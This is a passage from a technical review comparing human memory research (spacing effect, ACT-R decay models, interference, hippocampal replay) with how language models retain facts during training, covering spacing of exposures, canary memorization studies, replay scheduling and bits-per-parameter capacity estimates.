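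But the theory has trouble explaining why the best gap depends on how late the test is. The gap affects how quickly people forget, as well as how strong the memory is after the second session. If it affected only that strength, the same gap would be best for every test. Manipulating attention or effort changes how much people learn but has little effect on how quickly they forget. Paying people to remember doesn't reduce the spacing effect, though it should if the effect came from a lack of effort.

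According to encoding-variability theory, a memory includes its context, such as the place, the person's mood and whatever else was on their mind. Context drifts over time, so two sessions far apart cover more of the contexts in which the person might later need the memory than two sessions close together. In simulations by Cepeda and colleagues, a simple version of this theory reproduced the finding that the best gap between sessions grows with the delay before the test but shrinks as a share of that delay.

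The theory also predicts that people are more likely to remember at least one of two different words when the words appear further apart, because the two contexts differ more. Ross and Landauer (1978) found no such benefit. Making people process an item in varied ways also often fails to improve their memory of it.

According to study-phase retrieval theory, the second presentation helps because it makes a person recall the first. If the first is still in mind, there is nothing to retrieve. Retrieval fails if the person has forgotten the first presentation, which would explain why very long gaps are less effective. Thios and D'Agostino (1976) found that a longer gap helped when the task required participants to retrieve the first presentation, but not when it didn't. This is strong evidence that retrieval matters, although in 2006 it was unclear whether the theory could also explain why the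 best gap grows with the delay before the test. *The right time to learn* (Smolen, Zhang and Byrne, 2016) describes a newer theory that combines retrieval with changing context and has correctly predicted the results of later experiments.

Spacing also helps bees, fruit flies and sea slugs learn, so conscious strategy can't fully explain the effect. Smolen and colleagues describe experiments in which five five-minute doses of serotonin, 20 minutes apart, strengthened the connections between sea slug neurons in a dish for more than a day. A continuous 25-minute dose did not do so reliably. In slices of rat brain, bursts of stimulation had a cumulative effect when they were 60 or 90 minutes apart, but not 10 or 40. One proposed reason is that a connection needs time to complete chemical changes before another stimulus can strengthen it. An artificial network's weights have no such waiting period,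 so a spacing effect in a language model would need a different cause.

### Decay that depends on activation

Pavlik and Anderson, in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory* (2005), offer a mathematical account based on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. In ACT-R, every study of an item leaves its own trace, which weakens as a power of its age. The item's activation, m, combines all its traces:

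m = ln(t₁^(−d₁) + t₂^(−d₂) + … + tₙ^(−dₙ))

Here t₁ is the age of the first trace in seconds, d₁ is its decay rate, and so on. Earlier versions of ACT-R used one decay rate for all traces, and *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) notes that this fails to produce a spacing effect. This is because, when the delay after the last study session is fixed, a longer gap between study sessions only makes the first trace older and weaker, so massed study would always be best.

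Pavlik and Anderson let each new trace's decay rate depend on the item's activation at the moment of study:

decay rate of the new trace = c × e^m + α

Here c and α are constants. The more active an item already is, the faster the new trace fades, so a trace formed after the item has had time to fade lasts longer. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) presents this rule alongside an earlier one that used only the time since the previous study, whereas activation also reflects all the practice before that.

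Activation determines the probability of recall through an S-shaped curve:

probability of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − m) ÷ s))

The threshold τ is the activation at which recall reaches 50%, and s sets how gradual the rise is. In an earlier version, *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect* (2003), Pavlik and Anderson estimated c = 0.232, α = 0.167, τ = −0.669 and s = 0.252. They also found that time between sessions causes less forgetting than time within a session, and counted it at 3.1% of its real length. With these values, two studies of a word pair give the following results:

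| Time between the two studies | Decay rate of the second trace | Recall 30 seconds later | Recall one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.32 | 89% | 17% |
| 1,000 seconds | 0.24 | 82% | 28% |

The estimates came from an experiment in which 40 people learned 104 Japanese words, with repetitions 2, 14 or 98 trials apart. Wider spacing lowered their scores during the first session but raised their scores on a test one or seven days later. The benefit grew with the number of repetitions. The model typically predicted scores to within about five percentage points, although it underestimated the benefit of spacing for some words that people had practised eight times.

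The model does less well over months. As the delay before a test grows, the best gap between study sessions gets longer but becomes a smaller share of that delay. Cepeda and colleagues (2008) report that they could not make the model reproduce both patterns.

In *Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models* (2009), Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues compared Pavlik and Anderson's model with one in which parts of the mental context drift at different speeds. They calculated the best schedule for three study sessions under a wide range of settings. In Pavlik and Anderson's model, the best schedule almost always had a longer gap first and a shorter one second. In the drifting-context model, it usually had equal or growing gaps, which seemed to match the limited experimental data. But Cepeda and colleagues' 2006 review found no reliable difference between the two, with average recall of 62%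 for growing gaps and 59% for equal gaps.

### Interference between memories

A decay formula predicts forgetting from elapsed time, but people also keep learning during that time, and the new learning may cause some of the forgetting. Jenkins and Dallenbach (1924) had two students learn lists of ten nonsense syllables and tested them after up to eight hours of sleep or ordinary waking activity. After eight hours, the students recalled more than half of the syllables if they had slept and about one in ten if they had stayed awake. Sleep may also strengthen memories directly, so new experiences may not explain the whole difference.

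Retroactive interference occurs when new learning impairs older memories, and proactive interference occurs when older learning makes it harder to remember something new. Someone who changes their password may forget the old one (retroactive) or keep typing it when they need the new one (proactive). To study both effects, experimenters often teach people two lists with the same cues but different answers, such as "table–river" and then "table–candle". A test on "river" measures retroactive interference, and a test on "candle" measures proactive interference. Control groups learn only one of the lists.

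In *Interference and Forgetting* (1957), Benton Underwood argued that much of the forgetting seen in laboratory experiments comes from what people learned earlier. For decades, most researchers had blamed it mainly on what people learned afterwards. Published experiments disagreed widely about how much people forget in a day, and many used the same participants for list after list. When Underwood arranged the results by the number of lists participants had already learned, most of the disagreement disappeared. People with no earlier lists recalled about 75% of a list after a day, while those who had learned many recalled about 25% or less.

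Underwood's comparison drew on experiments with different materials and procedures, so it was not a controlled test, but the trend was very strong. It changes how to interpret Ebbinghaus's curve, because Ebbinghaus had learned a huge number of syllable series, all drawn from the same small set of sounds. His savings of about a third after a day may reflect an overload of similar material more than how fast a single new memory fades.

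### Forgotten or out of reach

Interference can mean that a memory has weakened or disappeared, or that the person still has it but recalls something else instead. Ebbinghaus described a similar, older disagreement. Some thinkers, following Aristotle, believed that later impressions cover earlier ones but leave them intact. Others thought that a memory gradually breaks into parts and loses some of them. Ebbinghaus considered everyday experience too vague to decide between these views, and designed his relearning method partly to avoid that vagueness.

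Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to remove competition between answers. Participants learned two lists that paired the same cues with different answers. They were then asked to write down both answers to each cue, with plenty of time, so they didn't have to choose between them. After extensive practice on the second list, they could still recall only about half of the answers from the first. Competition at the moment of answering therefore could not fully explain the forgetting, and Barnes and Underwood concluded that learning the second list had partly erased the first.

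Tulving and Psotka (1971) showed that this conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of interference. Their participants learned up to six lists of 24 words, each with four words from each of six categories. The more lists people learned after a given list, the fewer of its words they could recall unaided. When the experimenters supplied the category names, most of the loss disappeared. The words were still in memory, but people had lost access to the categories that would have led to them.

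If a hint brings back an answer without giving it away, some of the memory must have survived. But when no hint works, the memory may be gone, or the experimenter may not have found the right hint. Measuring savings helps because relearning can reveal surviving traces even when every attempt at recall fails.

### Two learning systems

If the brain changed its general knowledge with every new event, it would risk overwriting what it already knew. This problem is especially severe in artificial neural networks. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain avoids it by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual events and represents similar ones with different groups of neurons, so that they interfere less. The neocortex, the brain's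 outer layer, learns slowly, building general knowledge from many experiences.

During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent memories, and each replay changes the neocortex a little. The neocortex therefore stores memories of new events gradually, over days or years, as they are mixed with older ones.

This theory fits the effects of brain damage. People who lose much of the hippocampus can hardly form new memories of events, and they often lose memories from the years before the damage while keeping older ones. Recordings from rats also provide direct evidence of replay. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found that hippocampal cells active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. This shows that the activity patterns recur, but not that the recurrence moves memories to the neocortex.

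Replay complicates comparisons of exposure counts between people and language models. Someone who reads once that Ada Verhoeven was born in Deventer may reactivate the memory many times. In ordinary pretraining, a model trains on the fact again only if the data contain it again.

The neocortex may sometimes learn quickly. Tse and colleagues (2007) trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places in an arena. The rats could then learn new pairs of flavours and places in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. New information that fits existing knowledge apparently needs much less repetition, which might also help explain why language models learn new facts about common entities more easily than facts about rare ones.

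## Repetitions close together or far apart in model training

People usually remember more when repetitions are far apart. Pavlik and Anderson's model reproduces this by making a new memory trace last longer if the item had already faded when it was repeated. The way training changes a network's weights has no obvious equivalent. Under the simplest assumptions about learning and forgetting, spreading out the exposures leaves the model with a weaker memory of the fact. Few experiments have varied the spacing of exposures while holding everything else fixed, so it is still unclear whether language models have a spacing effect like the human one.

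### Two exposures under simple decay

As in Gao and colleagues' model, let the strength of a fact run from 0 to 1, and suppose each exposure closes a fraction a of the remaining gap. The first exposure raises the strength from 0 to a. By the time of the second, the strength has decayed to ka, where k is the share that survives the interval. The second exposure closes a fraction a of what is now missing, which is 1 − ka:

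strength after two exposures = ka + a(1 − ka) = a + ka(1 − a)

With a = 0.3, two massed exposures give a strength of 0.51, since nothing fades between them (k = 1). If half the strength fades before the second exposure (k = 0.5), the result is 0.405. If all of it fades (k = 0), the second exposure starts from zero and the result is 0.3.

The second exposure adds more after a longer interval, because there is more left to learn. It adds 0.255 when half the strength has faded and 0.21 when none has. But this extra 0.045 doesn't make up for the 0.15 lost in between. The strength after the second exposure always rises with k, so the shortest interval always produces the highest strength. A delay before the test doesn't change the order, since both strengths shrink by the same factor.

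Simple decay therefore predicts that, when the time of the last exposure is fixed, spacing exposures further apart won't help a model retain a fact the way it helps people. Spacing would help only if a longer interval slowed later forgetting, or if it increased the gain from the second exposure by more than the model forgets in the extra time.

### A burst at a random point in the run

Developers rarely control when the last exposure to a particular fact comes, and this gives spreading a different kind of advantage. Suppose that strength halves in every quarter of a training run, and that exposures can come at the very end of the run or one, two or three quarters of the run before it. With a = 0.3 again, two exposures leave these strengths in the finished model:

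| Timing of the two exposures | Final strength |
|---|---|
| Both at the end | 0.51 |
| Both one quarter before the end | 0.26 |
| Both two quarters before the end | 0.13 |
| Both three quarters before the end | 0.06 |
| One at the end, one two quarters before | 0.35 |
| One a quarter before the end, one three quarters before | 0.18 |

If each burst is equally likely, bursts average 0.24. The two spread-out pairs average 0.26, although they use the same four moments equally often. The spread-out pairs do slightly better because the second exposure in a burst adds less when the model has just partly learned the fact. If the gains were additive, the two averages would be equal.

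Reliability differs much more. If a right answer needs a strength of 0.15, both spread-out pairs are enough, but only half of the bursts are. If it needs 0.4, only the burst at the end works.

The same reasoning applies to an invented birthplace that appears ten times in a run of 1.1 million steps. The line that Chang and colleagues fitted implies that a gain disappears after about 25,000 steps. If all ten exposures came in a burst at a random point, the finished model would keep a trace of the fact only about 2% of the time, but that trace would be large. If the exposures were 110,000 steps apart, a trace would remain about 23% of the time, but it would come from a single exposure. The line probably exaggerates long-term forgetting, but it shows how spreading exposures out can leave traces of more facts while making fewer of those traces strong enough for the model to answer with.

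A developer who can choose when the copies appear doesn't face this risk. In the Hubble experiments, models memorized more when all the copies appeared in the last quarter of the run than when they were spread over the whole run, as simple decay would predict.

### Prompts and simulated memories

Some demonstrations of spacing effects in AI systems don't involve training. The experimenter repeats a fact within a long prompt, either close together or far apart, and then asks the model about it. The model's weights don't change while it processes the prompt, and every repetition stays available word for word, so any advantage for spaced repetitions must come from how attention picks up text at different positions. That advantage isn't evidence about whether later training would overwrite the fact.

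A vector store is a database outside the model that holds texts as lists of numbers and returns the ones closest to a query. Programmers can simulate memory in it by giving each record a strength that fades with time and rises with use. The formula they choose determines whether spacing helps. Pavlik and Anderson's rule can favour spaced repetitions, while a single fixed decay rate favours repetitions close together. Such a simulation can show what a formula implies, but not whether gradient updates to a neural network follow it.

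### Closely packed copies in OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues directly compared close and widely spaced repetitions during the mid-training of a language model. For each of 60 pairs of scientific papers, they held out one paper and placed four copies of the other within 1% of the stage, or about 240 of its 23,852 steps, with no two copies in the same batch. By the end of the stage, the repeated papers had gained 0.0757 in log-probability per token over their held-out partners, compared with 0.0802 for papers whose four copies were spread more widely.

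Banaei and colleagues do not report a test of this difference, which is small compared with the variation between papers. If the packed papers varied as much as the spread ones, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.009, twice the difference. The data are compatible with a modest advantage for packed copies, no effect, or an advantage of about a quarter for spread copies.

Simple addition of the gains would also give a result near zero. Timing hardly affected the gain left at the end of this stage, and the gains from several copies roughly added up, so four exposures should leave about the same total wherever they fall. Unlike an experiment on human spacing, the comparison doesn't fix the time of the last exposure. If the spread copies fell at random, the last of the four would come about four-fifths of the way through the stage on average, compared with about halfway for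 a packed group.

### Secret codes 16 or 125 steps apart

A fine-tuning study, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026), did find an advantage for wider gaps. The researchers trained models on canaries, which are invented examples containing a made-up secret. Developers use them to measure how much private information a model might reveal from its training data. The spacing experiment used several models that process both images and text, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each canary paired a screenshot with a random code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. The code was masked in the screenshot, so the model could only produce it by learning which code belonged to which screenshot.

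Training took 313 steps, and each of 72 canaries appeared exactly twice. The second appearance came shortly before step 157, 227 or 297, and the first came 16, 63 or 125 steps earlier. After training, the researchers ranked the right code among 20,000 candidates by its probability and computed

score = log₂(20,000 ÷ rank)

A code ranked first scores 14.3, and one ranked in the middle scores 1. The paper calls this score "exposure", but the word here does not mean a training step that contains a fact. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median score was higher with a gap of 125 steps than with a gap of 16 at each of the three times when the second appearance could come.

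The learning rate could explain this result. It fell along a cosine curve during these runs, so a wider gap moved the first appearance to a time when each step changed the weights more. Assuming that the curve ended at zero, the learning rates for two of the groups would have been roughly as follows:

| Second appearance | Rate at first appearance, 125-step gap | Rate at first appearance, 16-step gap | Rate at second appearance |
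|---|---|---|---|
| Just before step 157 | 99% of peak | 62% of peak | 54% of peak |
| Just before step 297 | 46% of peak | 3% of peak | 1% of peak |

In the late group, the second appearance probably taught the model almost nothing. The comparison is mostly between one exposure at nearly half the peak learning rate and one at a learning rate of almost zero.

Schwarzschild and colleagues point out this confound. They also trained models on the same canaries at a constant learning rate, which would remove it, but their written results for those runs combine all three gaps. The learning rate had a large effect in another of their experiments. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open text model from OpenAI, on canaries that appeared eight times in the last fifth of the run. The median score was 13.3, the maximum for that test, with a constant learning rate and 1.3 with a cosine schedule.

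Even a clear result from this set-up would be weak evidence about pretraining. The models had already been pretrained, the whole run was shorter than many of the gaps between appearances of a rare fact in pretraining data, and the random codes were unrelated to anything else the models had learned.

The score for a canary also depended on which others were in the training data. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, canaries that appeared twice had a median score of 10.0. When the researchers replaced some ordinary examples with other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median for the original canaries rose to the maximum, although they were unchanged. The frequent canaries may have taught the model how to connect screenshots with codes, much as people who appeared often in the training data helped Zucchet and colleagues' models start learning about those who appeared rarely. The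 number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends partly on what else is in the training data.

### Repeated mentions on the same page

The closest repetitions of a fact are often within one document. If a page says three times that Ada Verhoeven was born in Deventer, all three mentions usually fall in the same training sequence and count as one exposure. The later mentions may add little, because the model can predict "Deventer" by copying it from earlier on the page.

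The canary study supports this. When the code was visible in the screenshot during training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to copy it instead of remembering it. After 128 appearances, its median score with the code hidden was 1.4. When the code was hidden during training, the score reached the maximum after four appearances. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern on text, with a median score below 1.2 after 64 appearances of a visible code.

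By this reasoning, three pages that each state the birthplace once should teach a model more than one page that states it three times. In pretraining, the model also has to predict the first mention on each page, which it can't copy from earlier text. The canary experiments computed the loss only on the copy, not on the visible code, so they probably understate how much a page with several mentions teaches.

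### The memorization window

Spacing also matters to developers who want to reuse a limited supply of good text over many epochs. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose that every model has a memorization window, a period during which it retains a text it has seen. They argue that repeating the text within this window adds little and eventually causes overfitting, and that repetition is more useful once the model has begun to forget the text.

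To estimate the window, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repetition. They then compared each saved checkpoint's loss on texts from different points earlier in training with its average loss on unseen text. The advantage for texts the model had seen was greatest about 150 million tokens after the exposure and shrank substantially between 1 and 5 billion tokens. The curves were nearly the same for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens. The learning rate was constant, and Chang and colleagues had found much the same with a constant rate.

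Zuo and colleagues next trained models of the same size on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems, mixed with different amounts of web text. They kept the data in the same order in every epoch, so each problem came back after exactly one epoch. They tracked accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems, which rose at first and later fell as the models overfitted:

| Length of an epoch | Share of web text | Accuracy peaked after about |
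|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion tokens | 6% | 30 epochs |
| 0.95 billion tokens | 16% | 125 epochs |
| 1.6 billion tokens | 50% | 175 epochs |
| 3.2 billion tokens | 75% | 125 to 190 epochs |

Overfitting came later with longer gaps between repetitions until the epoch reached 1.6 billion tokens, and doubling the gap again made little difference. All these peaks came far later than the commonly cited limit of about four useful epochs. The researchers suggest that further spacing stops helping once the gap exceeds the memorization window.

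But they lengthened the gap only by adding web text, which also made the training data more varied. A model trained on the mathematics problems alone, with an epoch of 0.8 billion tokens, did far worse than the one with 6% web text. Its gap was only slightly shorter, so the difference probably came from the variety of the data rather than the spacing. Accuracy was highest with epochs of 0.95 billion tokens, not with the longest epochs. The models with longer epochs had also trained for more steps in total by the time they had seen the same number of mathematics problems.

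Zuo and colleagues acknowledge the confound with the data mixture. The same problem affects their finding that repeated web text became as useful as new text when each epoch contained 4 billion tokens, because longer epochs also contained more distinct text. A better test would keep the mixture and the number of repetitions fixed and change only the order. For example, one training run could keep all the repetitions of each tenth of the mathematics problems in a separate part of the run, while another spread them over the whole run. The test would also have to account for the longer delay between the early problems and the final evaluation. The existing experiments also measure skill at mathematics, which may respond to repetition differently from memory for individual facts.

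### Recovery before a text returns

When a model trains on documents repeatedly in a fixed order, it can begin to recover a forgotten document before seeing it again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten gradient steps on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order. The loss on an article dropped when the model trained on it and rose as the model moved on to others. But from the second round on, the loss began to fall again before the article returned. For the first article, the loss peaked around the 60th article of the second round, and the model then recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

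Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the articles in each round, it didn't occur, and the loss on an article kept rising until that article came back. The effect was much stronger in models with at least 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and it also appeared in some image models.

The model never saw two articles together in one context, but after a few rounds it may process articles that are neighbours in the sequence in similar ways, so that training on one also reduces the loss on the others. This explanation is simpler and seems more likely than the one the name suggests, which is that the model has learned what comes next. It is supported by the finding that training on the article that normally came after a given one reduced the loss on it nearly as much as training on the one that came before.

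Anticipatory recovery shows that forgetting doesn't depend on the length of a gap alone, because a model can predict a text better at the end of a gap than in the middle, depending on what it trains on in between. Large-scale pretraining should show little of this effect because its data is normally shuffled. Fixed-order training like that of Zuo and colleagues could show some, but the effect was weak with only one gradient step per article, and nobody knows whether it occurs over epochs of a billion tokens.

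### Scheduling reviews like flashcards

Flashcard programs choose when to show each card according to how well the learner remembered it last time. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, applied this idea to continual pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on new text and try not to lose what it already knows. Replaying some of the old text is a common remedy. Their method, Spaced Repetition Training, uses an established flashcard algorithm called SuperMemo-2, or SM-2, to schedule both old and new texts:

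1. Each text starts with an ease factor of 2.5, an interval of one step and no successful reviews.
2. At each training step, the program fills up to a fifth of the batch with old texts that are due for review and the rest with new texts that are due.
3. The program computes the model's perplexity on each text before the weights change, and converts it into a recall score q from 0 to 5. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, and one of 5,000 or more earns a 0.
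4. It adds 0.1 − (5 − q) × (0.08 + 0.02 × (5 − q)) to the ease factor, which can't fall below 1.3.
5. If q is below 3, the text counts as forgotten and is due again at the next step. Otherwise the next interval is one step after the first success, six after the second, and from then on the previous interval multiplied by the ease factor.

A text that scores 5 every time would become due after 1, 6, 17 and 50 steps. The model still learns by ordinary next-token prediction, so the method changes only which texts appear in each batch.

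Atreya and colleagues compared this with training on new text alone and with two other ways of choosing texts. Uniform replay picks them at random, and perplexity-ranked replay always takes the ones the model currently predicts worst. All three replay methods aimed for 20% old text. The researchers updated TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on changes to Wikipedia articles and tested it with four-choice questions about old and new content:

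| Training | Old knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Uniform replay | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Perplexity-ranked replay | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Spaced Repetition Training | 49.0% | about 20% |

Spaced Repetition Training preserved far more old knowledge than the alternatives, but perplexity-ranked replay was better for new knowledge. On a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Spaced Repetition Training had a much smaller advantage over uniform replay on old knowledge, 51.6% against 46.2%. This difference is not large given the margins of about two percentage points on each score, which don't include variation between training runs.

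There are good reasons to doubt that the intervals caused the large difference on TinyLlama. Guessing among four options should give 25%, so forgetting alone can't explain a score of 11.7%. The training may have damaged the model's ability to answer in the expected format, in which case part of the gap between methods reflects how well the models followed the format rather than what they knew.

The runs also seem too short for the schedule to have had much effect. Atreya and colleagues describe a single pass over 31,729 new texts in batches of 512. If a fifth of each batch is old text, that pass takes about 77 steps and includes about 7,900 reviews, or one for every four of the 31,729 old texts. Most old texts would never have come up, and very few could have come up repeatedly at growing intervals. If the program picks at random among the texts that are due, it would have chosen old texts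 almost the same way as uniform replay.

The results are also surprisingly sensitive to the settings. In the test of different mixtures, accuracy on old Wikipedia questions was 49.6% with 20% old text, but only 23.6% with 5% and 23.4% with 35%. In a similar test on code, loosening the perplexity thresholds by 50% cut accuracy on old material from 24.4% to 4.8%. A real benefit of spacing would more likely change gradually with the mixture. Several independent runs at each setting would show whether the peak at 20% is more than chance.

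### What to review and when to review it

A replay method determines which texts are repeated and how long after they were last seen. Most methods inspired by human spaced repetition change both, so an improvement doesn't show that the interval mattered. Spaced Repetition Training, for example, repeats poorly predicted texts sooner and therefore more often. Its advantage over perplexity-ranked replay could also come from which texts it selects. Perplexity-ranked replay always takes the worst-predicted texts, which can fill the batches with garbled or inherently unpredictable material, so almost any more balanced selection might do better.

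*Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy* (Prakriya, Yen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, LFR (Learn, Focus, Review), that is mainly about which data to repeat. The training program tracks how well the model predicts different parts of the dataset and returns to difficult and varied parts that the model is more likely to forget. The resulting models had lower perplexity and higher accuracy than models trained on the full dataset, with 5% to 19% as many training tokens. The reduction in tokens could come entirely from spending less time on text the model already predicts well, so it is not evidence that any particular interval between repetitions is best.

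Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, tested the timing of replay more directly. Their models learned language tasks one after another, with 2% of the training examples from earlier tasks kept for replay. They measured time by how far the weights had moved, not by the number of steps. One "day" was the total movement during an initial 24 steps, and the models replayed earlier examples after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 such days, and so on. This measure of time resembles Xu and colleagues' cumulative learning rate.

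With the same total amount of replay, a 600-million-parameter model had these average scores across 15 tasks:

| Replay schedule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Growing intervals (days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on) | 42.5 |
| Equal intervals | 40.9 |
| Shrinking intervals | 37.2 |

Measuring time in training steps reduced the score for growing intervals to 41.3. These comparisons used only one order of the tasks, and the difference between growing and equal intervals is small.

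The replay schedule restarted with each new task, so growing intervals put most of the replay near the start of a task, when the weights were changing fastest. Replay at that point may protect older skills because they are most at risk then, whether or not the intervals grow afterwards. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and tested skills such as following instructions, so the best schedule for retaining individual facts when all of a model's weights are trained could differ.

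A well-controlled study of image classifiers found no benefit from scheduling. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two kinds of network on retinal scans and photographs of birds, recording after every epoch which training images each network classified correctly. From these records they estimated a forgetting rate λ for each image. Their sampler then favoured images with a high urgency:

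urgency = 1 − e^(−λg)

Here g is the number of epochs since the image last appeared in a batch. The researchers compared this sampler and several others with uniform sampling, drawing the same number of images per epoch in each case. They varied how strongly the sampler favoured urgent images, making them from about 3 to 28 times as likely to be drawn as the least urgent ones. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy. But with three runs per method, the study could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more.

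Images that a network often forgot in one run tended to be the ones it forgot in another, with rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.59, so unreliable forgetting rates don't explain the null result. But the forgetting was mostly brief, which left the sampler little lasting loss to prevent. More than half of the images were never misclassified after the network first learned them. When one was, it had about a 50% to 70% chance of being classified correctly after the next epoch. Fewer than 1% of images showed the steady decline that the urgency formula assumes. Every image also remained in regular use throughout training, whereas a rare fact in pretraining may be absent for tens of thousands of steps.

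## Limited capacity and interference between facts

Between appearances of a rare fact, the model trains on billions of tokens about other things. It may forget the fact because it lacks the capacity to store everything that would lower its loss. It may also have enough capacity but forget the fact because updates on other text change the weights that store it. A larger model or a smaller dataset helps when capacity is short, while replaying old text helps against overwriting.

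### Full models and overwritten models

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a way to tell the two causes apart. They fine-tuned small pretrained models on Spanish and tracked how much worse the models became at English. During fine-tuning, they penalized changes in a model's predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This text stood in for the original training data, so the penalty worked as a form of replay. If replay stops the forgetting, the model had room for both languages, but if the model still can't improve in Spanish without getting worse at English, it lacks the capacity for both.

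A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English, but a 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. When a model reaches capacity may depend on its size and data, but heavily trained models may have little capacity left.

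Unused capacity isn't enough for learning either. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier.

### Counting bits in synthetic biographies

Researchers measure a model's capacity to store facts in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

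Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and drew their attributes at random. Each person's birth date carries 16.0 bits, the birth city 7.6, the university 8.2, the major 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the gender 1, for a total of 47.6 bits (the individual figures are rounded). The city where a person works adds no information because the employer determines it. The names also carry some information, since the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use.

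Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies alone. To measure the facts stored, they added up the loss only on the tokens that spell out names and attributes:

bits per parameter = N × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)] ÷ P

Here N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters, and both losses are in bits per person. A model that guesses attributes at random has an attribute loss of 47.6 and gets no credit for them, while one that is certain of every right answer has a loss of zero and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. The 27.3 is log₂ of 160 million, the number of possible names.

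With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Cutting exposures tenfold reduced capacity by only about half, but it shows that a model's capacity for facts depends on the number of exposures as well as its size.

After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, models could also use the facts they had stored to answer questions about the other half, and did noticeably worse only when they were filled to the limit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

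Even weights that a model rarely uses can store facts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, called experts. One such model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a conventional model had only 1.3 times its capacity per parameter. In Li's test of obscure facts, the total number of parameters predicted the accuracy of mixture-of-experts models better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

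### Why random text gives a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They measured memorization as the total information in a dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions. As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

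The figure of 3.6 is closer to a model's total storage, while 2 is closer to the share available for facts in ordinary sentences. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of their random sequences, which contain nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn English sentences and how to connect a name with its attributes.

The models also trained for different lengths of time. Morris and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so the models saw the smaller datasets many thousands of times. One model saw the two largest datasets only about 500 and 250 times, and it retained about 82% and 55% of its usual amount on them. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that capacity depends on the number of exposures.

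On ordinary web text, memorization of individual passages rose until the model reached capacity, then fell as the dataset grew further. Meanwhile, predictions on new text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model unable to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. Storing shared patterns helps with grammar and common phrases, but not with Ada Verhoeven's birthplace, because no general pattern predicts that she was born in Deventer.

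Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the view that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer models on 45 to 49,920 random triples until the models had memorized every one, using up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searching extensively for the best training settings. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

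However, the parameter count excludes the embedding table, which has a row of weights for every token. Each invented entity had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset and could hold much of the information. The experiment supports the view that longer and better training raises capacity, but not that a fixed number of weights can store exponentially many random facts.

### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

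At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Leaving names aside, it is enough for

14,000,000,000 ÷ 47.6 ≈ 294 million biographies

A birthplace of 7.6 bits would take up the equivalent of about four parameters.

But filling the model this way would take about 21 trillion tokens of training, since it would have to see each of 294 million biographies 1,000 times, and a biography is roughly 70 tokens long. That is nearly the whole pretraining run of the K2-Horizon model, with almost nothing left for other text. With 100 exposures each, the biographies would take only about 2 trillion tokens, but the model would store only about half as much.

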